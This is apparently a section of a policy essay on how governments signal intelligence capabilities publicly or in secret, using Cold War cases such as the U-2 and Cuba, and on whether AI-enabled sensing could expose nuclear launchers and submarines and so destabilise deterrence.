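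### From laboratories to governments

The idea in Ding's model that applies best to states is that a receiver can learn from the sender's silence as well as its statements. A government with an irreplaceable source has the most to lose by revealing it. B might therefore guess that A could do without whatever it has chosen to show, and that A either has better sources in reserve or doesn't have much at all.

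But governments, unlike the laboratories in the model, often reveal capabilities in order to look strong. Strong states may be more eager to disclose than weak ones if they expect better terms once B understands the odds. B should then raise its estimate of A's strength, provided that weak states can't easily produce the same evidence. Without some idea of A's motive, B can't know whether to raise or lower its estimate.

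Inferring strength and intent from a disclosure is difficult because governments address several audiences at once. American intelligence officials often describe their AI to Congress or at industry conferences, where they also want to defend budgets and attract suppliers. A foreign analyst can reasonably discount such a speech as salesmanship, as OpenAI's chief executive did with Anthropic's warning. The same words would be harder to discount during a crisis, when nobody is debating the budget.

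Outside rewards also affect whether a disclosure is likely to be safe. In Ding's model, an accident would harm both laboratories, A and B. If A's only reason to warn is to make that accident less likely, its warnings reduce the total risk even after B's reaction, since otherwise A would not go to the trouble of issuing them. This no longer follows if someone rewards A for warning. Similarly, a government that gains votes or pleases allies by publishing intelligence may benefit even if the disclosure makes war more likely.

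Ding also considers letting A report to defenders without B finding out. In one numerical example, this option cut the share of public warnings that caused pursuit from about 61 percent to about 8 percent. B's belief about the laboratories that still warned in public stayed at 60 percent. A government could likewise warn a threatened ally privately, but the warning would then have no effect on the rival.

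Other parts of the model do not apply to a crisis between states. Its warnings are verifiable, unlike most claims about AI-enabled sensing. A company that falls behind loses a market and at worst rushes its research, whereas a state may fear for its survival and disperse its missiles or attack.

The model also assumes that B can still catch up. If B couldn't, evidence of A's progress would instead discourage B from investing, and advanced laboratories would have more reason to disclose their progress. Governments shouldn't be expected to respond the same way, because a state that thinks it is about to lose its ability to retaliate can't leave the competition as a company can drop a product that has no future. Patell and Guest warn that rivals might take extreme preventive action if they saw American AI as a severe enough threat, though the researchers they cite disagree widely about how likely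 that is.

### What will they do with it?

Even if B correctly judges what A can see, it still has to guess what A wants. Jervis's account of the security dilemma explains why this guess often goes wrong. Many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, whatever its intentions. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping, but Germans could see that the same navy could seize their trade and colonies.

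States try to infer a rival's intentions by looking for actions that a country satisfied with the existing order would have no reason to take. At a naval conference in 1930, Japan wanted 70 percent as many heavy cruisers as the United States, which insisted on 60 percent. A Japanese spokesman said the refusal suggested that the Americans wanted to keep open the possibility of attacking. The British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, used similar reasoning in January 1939, when he asked Mussolini why Germany wanted more weapons when its army was already too strong for anyone to attack. Chamberlain's suspicion was right, but Jervis warns that such conclusions are often wrong because states underestimate how threatening they look to others.

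A rival can ask the same question about surveillance. To get warning of an attack, A needs to notice unusual numbers of B's launchers leaving their garrisons, but it has much less need to know where each one is at every moment. If A reveals that it tracks launchers individually and continuously, B has some reason to think that A wants more than warning. A might answer that it doesn't want to lose sight of a launcher that is about to fire, but B would have no way to check that this is A's real motive.

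Jervis thought that some equipment could show peaceful intentions. He classed systems that warn of an attack as purely defensive, because they don't make a first strike easier. He considered equipment for hunting missile submarines mostly offensive, and a state that wanted to reassure its rival could decline to develop it. But he saw problems with this, because a state may study submarine hunting to learn whether its own submarines are safe, and navies also need to hunt submarines that attack ships.

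AI-enabled sensing makes these problems worse because the same system is used for both warning and targeting. A state that gave up the offensive use would also lose much of its warning. Similarly, *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) describes how other states find it hard to tell why a country is building a large general-purpose AI model, because converting a civilian model to military use is relatively cheap.

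B also has to consider that A's intentions might change. Patell and Guest note that most theories of costly signals assume a state is either aggressive or not, and stays that way. But new leaders take over, and a government that never planned an attack may consider one after discovering that it could work. B might therefore believe that the officials who published the photograph meant no harm and still worry about who will use the system next. A's promises of restraint would have to address that worry too.

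A may also misjudge B's reaction. Snyder describes two common biases that Jervis identified: leaders overestimate how far a rival intends the harm it causes, and underestimate how far the rival is reacting to what they themselves have done. A's analysts may therefore mistake B's attempt to protect its launchers for preparation for war, without considering that their own photograph may have prompted it.

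## Telling the rival in secret

Publishing intelligence can make it harder for a rival's leaders to back down, because their own citizens and allies are watching. A government can instead use secret signalling, which conveys strength or intent to the rival while hiding the signal from the wider public. Examples include a conversation between diplomats, a flight that only the rival's radar can pick up, or weapons sent to rebels the rival is fighting. Political scientists long doubted that a rival had much reason to believe such messages.

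### Why secret messages seemed empty

The doubt came from the idea of audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public threat and then backing down. The risk of that damage makes a public threat a costly signal. The public can't punish a leader for dropping a threat it never heard, so private threats looked like cheap talk.

Leaders often act as though they disagree. *Assessing Credibility* (Framel, 2023) quotes President Nixon telling the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev in 1972 to "rely on what I say in private channel" and not on what anyone else told him.

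Scholars have suggested several reasons why a private statement might still have consequences for the government that makes it. Anne Sartori's, as summarised by Trager (2024) in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*, is that governments have to bargain with each other again and want to keep a reputation for honesty. Trager (2024), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, adds that even a private threat can cause a breach in relations that spreads to other issues. A government that cares little about the dispute won't risk that, so the threat is evidence that the government cares. The possible lasting damage that makes the threat believable is also its drawback, because a rival that has become more suspicious is harder to reassure.

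In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) used more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958–63 to measure how the White House's view of Soviet resolve changed after Soviet actions, public statements and private statements. Actions had far more influence than either kind of statement, and private statements had more than public ones. Katagiri and Min think public statements had less influence than private ones because they were noisier. American monitors recorded over 10,700 public Soviet items on Berlin, aimed at many audiences, whereas a private message had one intended reader.

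They also describe a public signal that went wrong. In October 1973, during a Middle East war, the United States put its forces on high alert to show Moscow its resolve. Many Soviet leaders were puzzled and decided that Nixon was trying to distract Americans from the Watergate scandal.

*Audience Costs and the Credibility of Public versus Private Threats*, a survey experiment with 1,203 Americans, found that both public and private threats made people think a country would stand firm, and that public threats were slightly more effective. The Berlin documents are better evidence about governments, because they record what officials thought while the danger was real, but they cover only one side of one crisis.

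Most of this research concerns threats, which are claims about what a government is willing to do. The credibility of evidence about what a government can see depends much less on publicity. B can check the coordinates of its own hidden launcher equally well whether A publishes them in a newspaper or sends them through a diplomat. If the source is fragile, A is also as likely to lose it by telling B privately as by telling everyone, because B is the one who will try to shut it off.

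### Covert acts as messages

A government can also send a message by doing something that the rival will notice but the public will not. Carson and Yarhi-Milo (2017), in *Covert Communication*, ask whether the target of such an act can understand the basic message (intelligibility) and has reason to believe it (credibility).

They argue that covert signals are intelligible because rivals and local allies can usually see covert action, even when the public can't, and because states have enough shared experience to interpret it. Adrian Hänni, a historian writing for Centrum Balticum, sorts covert signals by audience: a government's own officials, other governments and armed groups, or the wider public. One act can send a signal to several of these audiences. When Israeli agents killed a Latvian Nazi collaborator in Uruguay in 1965, they left documents about his crimes for the world to read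 and were also warning other war criminals in hiding.

Carson and Yarhi-Milo give three reasons why a covert act might be credible:

- **Sunk costs.** The government spends money and weapons that it can't get back.
- **Counter-escalation risks.** The rival may respond by increasing its own involvement.
- **Domestic political risks.** The leader will be in trouble at home if the operation comes out.

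They tested this on Soviet and American covert interventions in Angola and Afghanistan, using declassified records. Both rivals and local partners noticed the secret supply of weapons and drew conclusions about the supplier's resolve.

Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia may be another example. From March 1969, American B-52s attacked North Vietnamese bases there while the administration hid the raids from the American public. Hanoi knew about them but could hardly protest without admitting that it had troops in Cambodia. The episode suggests that Nixon wanted to convey his intentions and put pressure on Hanoi. It is weaker evidence that such pressure works, because the bombing also had an ordinary military purpose and North Vietnam kept fighting.

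O'Rourke (2017), in *Article Review 76*, found the argument persuasive but asked why a rival wouldn't take secrecy as a sign of weakness. Covert action costs less than open intervention, is less likely to escalate, and lets a leader deny responsibility. O'Rourke counted 66 covert American attempts at regime change during the Cold War and only 6 open ones. In cases such as Guatemala in 1954, officials knew an invasion was more likely to succeed but didn't think the stakes justified it.

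Carson and Yarhi-Milo answer that when a leader clearly can't act openly, the rival will compare covert action with doing nothing. This argument works for a covert war against a nuclear power, where open intervention might start a world war, but less well where a government could have acted openly and chose not to. O'Rourke also asks how the target knows that an operation is meant as a signal, since governments have many other reasons for secrecy. The same problem arises when a rival notices a drone over its launchers and has to decide whether the drone was meant to be seen.

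### Letting the rival back down

In *Efficient Secrecy*, Kurizaki (2007) uses a formal model to show that private threats can be as effective as public ones, even though they are less believable. In the model, the leader who receives the threat also has an audience at home, so giving way to a public threat means humiliation as well as losing whatever is in dispute.

For illustration, suppose B's leader would lose 20 points by giving up a disputed island, another 30 by doing so under public pressure, and 100 by going to war. If A threatens war publicly, B's leader should give way only if the chance that A means it is above 50 percent. If A threatens privately, the threshold is 20 percent. A private threat that B's leader thinks is 30 percent likely to be real would therefore work, but a public one would fail even at 45 percent.

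Kurizaki's historical example is the Alaska boundary dispute between the United States and Canada, whose foreign policy Britain still controlled. In 1903, President Theodore Roosevelt let British leaders know privately that he would use troops to enforce the American line if arbitration failed. The British member of the tribunal then sided with the Americans, and Britain could present the result as a legal judgment, though it still infuriated Canadians.

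### Rivals who keep each other's secrets

Sometimes the rival has its own reasons to keep quiet. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly flew combat missions against American aircraft. *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret* (Winter-Levy, 2019) describes American intelligence reports from 1951 and 1952 that as many as 30,000 Russians were involved and that a "de facto air war" existed between the two sides. Washington helped to hide the Soviet role, even though it could have embarrassed Moscow by announcing it.

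Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars* (2018) explains this as an attempt to keep the war limited. If Americans had learned that Russians were killing their pilots, many would have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union. Silence spared both governments that pressure and showed each that the other wanted to avoid a larger war. In an interview with E-International Relations (*Austin Carson*, 2019), he said that a government that exposes a rival's breach of well-known limits appears not to care much about those limits itself. He also acknowledged the danger that a government may be more willing to intervene if it expects its rival to keep quiet.

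Carson's theory correctly explained 12 of the 16 interventions he studied, according to John Schuessler's review in *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars*, introduced by Goddard (2020). But Schuessler saw a tension in the theory, which needs a larger war to be so terrible that both sides want to avoid it, yet likely enough that they go to great lengths to prevent it. He also pointed out that the great powers could tolerate losing these conflicts. Two governments may be less willing to protect each other's secrets when one thinks its survival is at stake.

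### The U-2: four years of knowing

The U-2 was an American spy plane that flew at about 70,000 feet, too high for Soviet fighters to reach. It began crossing the Soviet Union on 4 July 1956. The Americans hoped that Soviet radar would rarely detect it. Alexander Orlov, a colonel in the Soviet air defence forces at the time, recalls in *The U-2 Program* that radar tracked the flights from the start, with some gaps.

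On 10 July, the Soviet government sent the American embassy a protest that listed the routes of the first two U-2 flights, revealing an intelligence capability of its own. *Metz, France*, a reprint of part of a CIA history, explains that the note left out Moscow and Leningrad because Soviet radar had lost the planes there. The fuller history by the CIA (1992) reports that the routes showed Washington that Soviet radar could follow a U-2 for long periods. President Eisenhower stopped the flights that evening and said a week later that he had "lost enthusiasm" for them. He thought the American reaction to such flights over the United States would be "drastic".

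The disclosure restrained the Americans only for a while. The CIA started a project to make the U-2 harder for radar to detect, and flights over the Soviet Union resumed in 1957. The State Department had published the protest and its own reply, but the public learned nothing about the U-2 because the Soviets had described the intruder as a twin-engine bomber and the department had denied only that "military planes" had been there.

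Soviet leaders had little reason to say more because, according to the U.S. State Department's *U-2 Overflights and the Capture of Francis Gary Powers, 1960*, publicity would have drawn attention to their inability to shoot the planes down. But they had not accepted the flights. They were building better radars, fighters and missiles, and they punished officers for failing to stop a U-2 that spent more than six hours in Soviet airspace on 9 April 1960.

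On 1 May, a Soviet missile brought down a U-2 near Sverdlovsk, about two weeks before Eisenhower and Khrushchev were due to meet in Paris. American officials assumed that the pilot, Francis Gary Powers, was dead, and said that a weather plane had gone missing in Turkey. Khrushchev announced on 5 May that his forces had shot down a spy plane, but he didn't mention Powers. He later wrote that he wanted the Americans to keep repeating their story. On 7 May, he revealed that Powers was alive and had confessed.

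### What publicity changed in 1960

The Soviet government had known about the flights for almost four years, so it learned little about American intentions from the shootdown. But it now had a pilot and a wreck to show, and could publicise the flights without revealing its own weakness. Eisenhower had to decide whether to admit responsibility.

Khrushchev had left Eisenhower a way out by blaming the head of the CIA, Allen Dulles, who offered to resign. According to the State Department account, Khrushchev would have gone ahead with the summit if Eisenhower had denied knowledge of the flights and the United States had apologised. But Eisenhower didn't want to seem to have lost control of his government, so on 11 May he took full responsibility and defended the flights as necessary. If Khrushchev then did nothing, he would seem to accept that the United States had a right to spy on his country.

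The two American accounts differ on what Eisenhower said next. According to the State Department account, he planned to continue the flights. According to the CIA history, he left the question open on 11 May, although he had already approved a recommendation to stop provocative operations. He then told Khrushchev in Paris that the flights would not resume. He refused to apologise, and the summit collapsed on 16 May. If the CIA history is right, Khrushchev had already got the change in behaviour he wanted, and the remaining quarrel was about a public apology, which is the kind of obstacle we would expect from Kurizaki's argument.

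Publicity probably wasn't the only cause. The two sides were far apart on Berlin, and Orlov recalls Soviet leaders treating the May Day flight as a deliberate provocation while the plane was still in the air. The strain also contributed to the later breakdown of disarmament talks, according to *U-2 Incident Wrecks Paris Summit Meeting*. Four years of silence kept the flights from wrecking diplomacy but also gave the Soviet Union time to build a missile that could reach the plane.

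### Cuba: a week of secrecy

In 1962, the Soviet Union secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. A U-2 photographed launch sites there on 14 October, and Kennedy learned about them two days later. He kept the discovery secret until 22 October. When the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, told him on 18 October that Soviet aid to Cuba was defensive, Kennedy didn't mention the photographs.

Some of Kennedy's advisers wanted to approach Moscow privately first. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to the Soviet Union, proposed a letter to Khrushchev before any military action. If it worked, Khrushchev could remove the missiles before the world knew they were there. Others objected that he might draw out the talks while his crews finished the sites, or announce the deployment himself and threaten war if the Americans attacked. The crews might also hide the missiles in the woods, which would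 ruin any plan for an air strike. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, tried to draft a letter that met these objections, but gave up.

The objections were reasonable because a private warning gives the rival time as well as room to retreat, and the missiles would become more dangerous within days. In Alaska, by contrast, a few more months had made no military difference.

On 22 October, Kennedy revealed the missiles on television, demanded that the Soviet Union remove them and announced a naval blockade of Cuba. Moscow's ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had received the text of the speech about an hour earlier. At the United Nations on 25 October, the American ambassador, Adlai Stevenson, challenged his Soviet counterpart to deny that the missiles existed and then displayed the photographs. Stevenson was trying to convince other governments, some of which had doubted the American claim,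 since Khrushchev already knew about the missiles. The photographs revealed less about American surveillance than they would have before 1960, because the U-2 was now public knowledge.

Publicity made it harder for Khrushchev to retreat, and a surveillance flight nearly ended efforts to reach a settlement. On 27 October, a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. According to Orlov, a general on the island gave the order after failing to reach his superiors, and Moscow told its forces that they had been "hasty". Kennedy rejected a Pentagon proposal to strike back immediately.

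### The private settlement

That evening, the president's brother Robert told Dobrynin that American missiles would leave Turkey within a few months if Moscow kept this part of the deal secret. The next day, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles from Cuba in return for an American promise not to invade the island.

Secrecy here mainly protected Kennedy, who could give up the missiles in Turkey without appearing to trade away an ally's defence. Khrushchev had to retreat in public and couldn't show what he had gained. *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026) uses the settlement to illustrate how a public act can hide a secret one. When people see a government get what it wanted for no obvious reason, they suspect that something happened in secret. The blockade and the promise not to invade gave Americans an adequate explanation for the Soviet withdrawal, so they had less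 reason to look for another.

It is hard to say how much the secret offer mattered. Some historians who have worked with Soviet records think Khrushchev had already decided to withdraw before Dobrynin's report reached him. Framel concludes from the crisis that private signals sometimes mattered in their own right but were closely tied to public ones. The sequence of events supports this. The blockade gave Khrushchev more to lose by refusing, and the private channel made it easier for both leaders to agree.

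### Three ways to reveal AI-enabled sensing

Suppose A's software can find many of B's hidden launchers, and A wants B to know this without telling anyone else. A could brief B's officials in private, give a demonstration that only B can detect, or leave material where B's spies will find it. Any judgement about these methods has to rest on theory and older cases, because governments would keep recent ones secret.

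In a private briefing, A can choose what to tell B's leaders, explain what it wants, and promise not to attack if B complies. B can also ask for proof by challenging A to find launchers that B has picked at random. In the earlier example, one correct answer made B 90 percent sure that A had the better software, and a second would make it about 99 percent sure. B would never set such a test in public, and even in private it should avoid confirming A's answers, because confirmed answers would give A verified examples for training its software.

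B can retreat after a briefing by returning its launchers to their garrisons and saying an exercise has ended. It may still refuse, as Putin did after CIA director William Burns's private warning in 2021. The briefing could also look like an ultimatum. B might wonder why A hasn't told its own allies, and suspect that A wants to keep them from objecting to a surprise attack. A would worry, as Kennedy's advisers did, that its rival would use the time to hide its launchers or get them ready to fire.

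A demonstration is more convincing than words but harder to interpret. A could fly a drone over each of B's hiding places in turn, or have a warship waiting wherever B's submarine comes up. B's crews would learn of it first, and they may be frightened, out of contact with their leaders or too embarrassed to report that someone has found them. Even if the news reaches B's leaders, they may blame a spy rather than software.

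During the Cuban crisis, American destroyers dropped small practice charges to make Soviet submarines surface. Washington had told Moscow about the procedure, but the crews apparently didn't know. One submarine, B-59, carried a nuclear torpedo, and a crew member later said that the captain had ordered it made ready because he thought war might have begun. Accounts differ on how close he came to using it. B's launcher crews could likewise mistake a drone overhead for the start of an attack, because A would fly the same route to prepare a strike. They can drive away without public embarrassment, but seeing the drone doesn't assure them that A will leave them alone if they do.

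The third method is to leave material for B's spies, for example by letting a known agent copy a report on the software's test results. B's intelligence service may trust the report because it thinks A wanted to keep it secret. But it may also suspect a trick, since the United States used Soviet spying to spread false details about stealth aircraft. A also can't be sure that the report will reach B's leaders, or that B's analysts won't change its meaning on the way.

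This method makes retreat easiest for B's leaders because they have received no demand and can change course without appearing to give in. But they have also received no promise, and if the report lists launcher positions, they may think they have uncovered a secret plan of attack. A can't correct them without admitting that it planted the report.

With all three methods, outsiders may notice the result even if they never learn the cause. Winter-Levy points out that commercial satellite images, smartphones and private investigators have made covert activity much harder to hide. If dozens of B's launchers return to base overnight, somebody will probably publish a picture and ask why. Both governments would then need a believable explanation, and A would have to resist claiming victory.

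## When being seen means being open to attack

Whether a government reveals its surveillance in public or in private, the news is most alarming when it concerns weapons that the rival keeps for nuclear retaliation. A state that can't hide its missile launchers may lose its means of deterring a nuclear attack, which is more serious than the battle it might lose if it couldn't hide its tanks.

A state deters nuclear attack with weapons that would survive one, and many would survive only because an attacker can't find them. AI may make them easier to find. If the state learns this during a crisis, it has no time to build better protection, so it may send its launchers out of their garrisons, give local commanders authority to fire, or fire before it loses the chance. Revealing the capability could therefore start a war, though some parts of this argument are much weaker than others.

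### Which weapons depend on hiding

Countries protect their second-strike forces in different ways. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. Russia and China also have road-mobile launchers, large trucks that carry nuclear missiles. The United States has no such trucks, but it has submarines, bombers and missiles in underground silos. Silo locations are known, so a country has to strengthen its silos or be ready to launch the missiles before enemy warheads arrive.

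In March 2026, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace discussed these forces on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Lalwani listed three ways to stop a rival from retaliating. An attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once (what strategists call a "splendid first strike"), disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop any missiles that survived.

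AI-enabled sensing matters most for the first of these, but killing a country's leaders might not prevent retaliation either. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to fire if a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, for the same purpose.

### The odds against a hundred launchers

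Suppose B has 100 mobile launchers and A finds and destroys each one with probability p. If the results are independent, 100(1 − p) launchers survive on average, and the chance that A destroys them all is p¹⁰⁰. When p is 0.9, 10 launchers survive on average and A has about a 0.003 percent chance of destroying them all. When p is 0.99, one survives on average and A's chance of destroying them all is about 37 percent. To be 90 percent sure of destroying every launcher, A would need a p of about 0.999.

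That is a very high standard because p covers the whole attack. If A finds 95 percent of the launchers and destroys 95 percent of those it finds, p is only about 0.9.

Analysts disagree about how much ten surviving launchers matter. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the attacker. But US policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which is based on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty. A government that holds this view would care a great deal about raising p from 0.5 to 0.9, even though a perfect strike would still be almost impossible. B can't be sure how A's leaders think, so the 0.003 percent figure may not reassure it much.

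### When one model makes all the mistakes

The calculation assumes that A's chance of finding each launcher is independent of whether it finds the others. But A would probably use the same model to search for all of them, and a trick that works against the model once may work every time.

Suppose the software has a 90 percent chance of working as well as it did in tests, in which case A destroys each launcher with probability 0.99. In the other 10 percent of cases, B has new camouflage that the model can't recognise, and the probability is only 0.09. The average is still 0.9, but the chance of destroying all 100 launchers rises to about 33 percent. There is also a 10 percent chance that about 91 launchers survive.

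Shared errors can also guarantee that some of B's launchers survive. If B keeps ten launchers in a type of shelter that the model never recognises, A will always miss those ten, even if it destroys the other 90.

| How A's errors arise | Average number of survivors | Chance of destroying all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, with p = 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| Independently, with p = 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
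| New camouflage may fool the model everywhere | 10 | 33% |
| The model always misses the same ten | 10 | 0% |

A can therefore learn very little about its chance of a perfect strike from an average test score of 90 percent. B knows even less, and might fear that A's software is performing better than its average.

A could use a second model to check the first, but the two might make the same mistakes. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) describes research showing that an image altered to fool one neural network often fools others developed independently. Researchers can design such images without access to the target model by developing them on a substitute model. Most of these experiments used computer-generated images, and fooling a radar and a camera at the same time would be harder.

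A may also be wrong about p. Engineers trained an experimental US Air Force program to recognise a single missile seen at an oblique angle. When they tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right 25 percent of the time, but its own estimate of its success rate was 90 percent. A leader who believed that estimate would expect about ten launchers to survive, when at least 75 would. The press reported the experiment in 2021, and image recognition has improved a lot since then. But B may save its best tricks for a war, so A can't test even a much better model against them.

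In a long conventional war, engineers can fix such problems as they appear. During the 1991 Gulf War, incoming missiles broke up in flight and confused the American Patriot defence system, which needed eleven software changes before it worked properly. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a nuclear attacker would have to succeed on the first attempt.

### Finding launchers on land

To track a launcher, A has to see it often. Satellite cameras can't see through darkness or thick cloud, so on average they can observe the land only about 30 percent of the time. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of weather records for four American submarine and bomber bases and found that cameras could have seen all four at once less than 1 percent of the time.

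Radar works at night and through cloud. In *Hide and Seek*, a 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, MacDonald simulated radar satellites searching for mobile launchers. Tracking the launchers would take at least 50 satellites and cost a few hundred billion dollars.

Small radar satellites have become much cheaper. In 2007, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that designing and building 21 large ones for the military would cost $33–46 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds small ones for $5–10 million each. Each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground as a large one, so A would need around 2,100 to match the 21, at a cost of about $10–21 billion excluding launch. The cost of radar satellites therefore protects launchers less than it used to.

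A also has to tell launchers apart from other vehicles. In an example from Fetter and Sankaran, an algorithm that mistakes only 0.01 percent of other vehicles for launchers could still produce about 100 false targets for every real one, or 10,000 for B's whole force. B can make the problem worse by disguising its launchers. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a mobile nuclear missile that would travel in what looked like an ordinary lorry. Even with the sharpest satellite pictures, analysts could not have distinguished it from hundreds of thousands of others on Soviet roads.

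A then has to hit the launcher, but long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive. In half an hour, a launcher that can drive at 40 kilometres an hour in any direction could be anywhere within about 1,260 square kilometres. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that A would need up to a dozen warheads for each launcher confined to a single road, and at least several dozen if it could use other roads or drive across country. A could instead send new coordinates to missiles in flight, but the United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles to receive them, because an enemy might interfere with the signal.

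MacDonald concluded that cheap countermeasures would probably keep mobile launchers safe from radar satellites. Fetter and Sankaran also think a capable country could hide its launchers, but they doubt its leaders would feel safe without building more weapons. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) gave a more worrying assessment, arguing that the United States and others were becoming better able to attack mobile nuclear forces. American commanders have a similar problem with their own conventional launchers in the Pacific. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling, 2026) describes those launchers' survival as in question.

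These studies give good reasons to doubt that A could destroy every launcher. They are much less informative about how many it could destroy in a partial attack, the number that matters to a government that believes in damage limitation.

### Finding submarines

The evidence on submarines is more reassuring. *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (Sanchez, August 2026) assessed the main technologies that might expose submarines carrying nuclear missiles, including quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI. It found that only using AI to process passive sonar improved detection. Passive sonar picks up the noise a submarine makes, and AI can help separate that noise from other sounds in the sea.

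Sanchez considers this gain real but "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". In Sanchez's view, it poses no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that can survive today, and a serious threat is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Stefanick (2025) explains in *Undersea nuclear forces* that making sonar more sensitive finds more submarines but also causes more false alarms, and that no algorithm can fully make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean. Nuclear submarines are already so hard to detect that they occasionally collide with each other.

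The other technologies also have physical limits. According to Fetter and Sankaran, a fast submarine near the surface makes waves 10 to 20 centimetres high, which a radar satellite might detect if the submarine's approximate location were already known. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves. Conventional magnetic sensors can detect a missile submarine from a few hundred metres away, and a quantum sensor might reach 10 kilometres at the theoretical limit. Even with that range, A would need more than 30,000 sensors to cover 10 million square kilometres, and American submarines have access to several times that area.

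Sanchez's conclusion applies to submarines that are hard to find now, but some countries' submarines are easier to find than others. Stefanick writes that American attack submarines can detect Chinese and Russian missile submarines, which have to leave from ports close to US allies, more easily than the reverse. China and Russia therefore keep many of their missile submarines in "bastions", areas near home that they can defend with ships, aircraft and mines. New underwater sensors may help the defender more, because it can install and maintain them close to its own coast. Stefanick expects all three countries' submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

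### What a large lead in AI might change

These forecasts assume that the defender can keep up. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, asked whether AI as capable as humans across most tasks would break nuclear deterrence. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large lead could do so. A successful attacker would have to meet six requirements:

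- prevent the rival from launching on warning
- find and destroy its submarines
- find and destroy its mobile launchers
- destroy its silos
- intercept any missiles that survive
- overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons

Pimpale thinks cost has been the main obstacle to building missile interceptors. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, building interceptors makes little sense. But AI might cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. A country with a large lead in AI could then build interceptors for $1 million or less each, while its rival still paid the old price for missiles.

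A tenfold cost reduction looks optimistic. Pimpale's evidence includes the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend about 50 to 70 percent of their money on research and administration. If AI made all of that work free, total costs would still be between a third and a half of current costs. The remaining savings would have to come from manufacturing and parts, and Pimpale argues that much of their cost also comes from intellectual work that AI could do.

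The plan for finding submarines depends on satellites that detect wakes and lasers that can reach up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow each submarine. Fetter and Sankaran think detecting wakes by satellite would rarely work.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani are more doubtful. They emphasise that an attacker would have to deal with submarines, launchers and silos at once, and that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. The defender could respond with cheap measures that don't require advanced AI, such as putting netting over roads, driving launchers faster or playing recordings of submarine noise underwater. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a missile defence system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

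An attacker also couldn't rehearse the strike. Lalwani asked what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Even a president who believed this might not risk nuclear war by acting on it.

The disagreement is partly about speed. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that if AI improves faster than rivals can adapt, one side's forces could be exposed for dangerous periods. Winter-Levy added that a rival would notice if a navy filled the ocean with sensors, but might not notice if software began to extract more information from data its owner already collected. Until somebody tells B about such software, B has no reason to panic or to fix its weakness.

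### Acting on fear

B has to respond to what it believes A can do. Suppose A's software is poor and would let it destroy only 20 of B's 100 launchers. A publishes a few impressive photographs, and B now thinks there is a one in five chance that A could destroy each launcher with probability 0.99. B therefore believes an attack would have about a 7 percent chance of destroying all 100. The true chance is practically zero, but B won't ignore what it believes is a 7 percent chance of losing its whole force.

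B's response could be dangerous even though A's software is weak. Winter-Levy warned that a country might make its launchers drive faster, reduce radio contact with them or let lower-ranking officers order a launch. These measures make it more likely that some weapons will survive and be used in retaliation, but they also make accidents more likely.

Horowitz discusses a similar risk from launch on warning, in which a country fires when its sensors report an attack instead of waiting for the first explosion. In 1983, a Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that the alarm was false and reported a malfunction. Officers who have just been told that their country's launchers are exposed may find it harder to assume that an alarm is false.

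Moving the launchers can also tempt A to attack. They are easiest to find in their garrisons, so if A expects a war and sees B preparing to move them, its best chance may be to strike immediately. Fetter and Sankaran note that this could happen even if A can't continuously track the launchers after they leave. Poor tracking could make the temptation stronger, because A would have little chance of finding them later.

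A rival may react to claims about technology that doesn't work yet. Pimpale expects countries that fear AI to build more weapons and rely more on launch-on-warning before anyone has built the systems they fear. In September 2025, The Guardian described a "drumbeat" of announcements about new ways to detect submarines, most from China and many speculative.

China is also building real sensors. In *China's burgeoning undersea sensor net aims to turn the ocean transparent*, Graham and Singer describe a network with five layers, from the seabed to space. According to Chinese state media, a 2025 exercise with Russia was meant to leave deep-diving submarines with nowhere to hide. If Sanchez is right, the network won't expose American missile submarines soon. But an American government that believed China's claims could put its other nuclear forces on higher alert during a crisis.

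### How much vulnerability leaders have tolerated

Nuclear powers have often been vulnerable without attacking first. In 1961, the Soviet Union did not fire its few long-range missiles, even though they were unprotected and Moscow knew Washington had seen through its boasts. Moscow later moved its missile submarines closer to home after learning that the US Navy was tracking them.

The United States then threatened those submarines openly. According to Stefanick, the US Maritime Strategy of 1986 stated that American attack submarines would enter the Soviet bastions and attack missile submarines there throughout any war. This was about as clear as a public threat to a second-strike force can be, and it did not lead to a Soviet attack.

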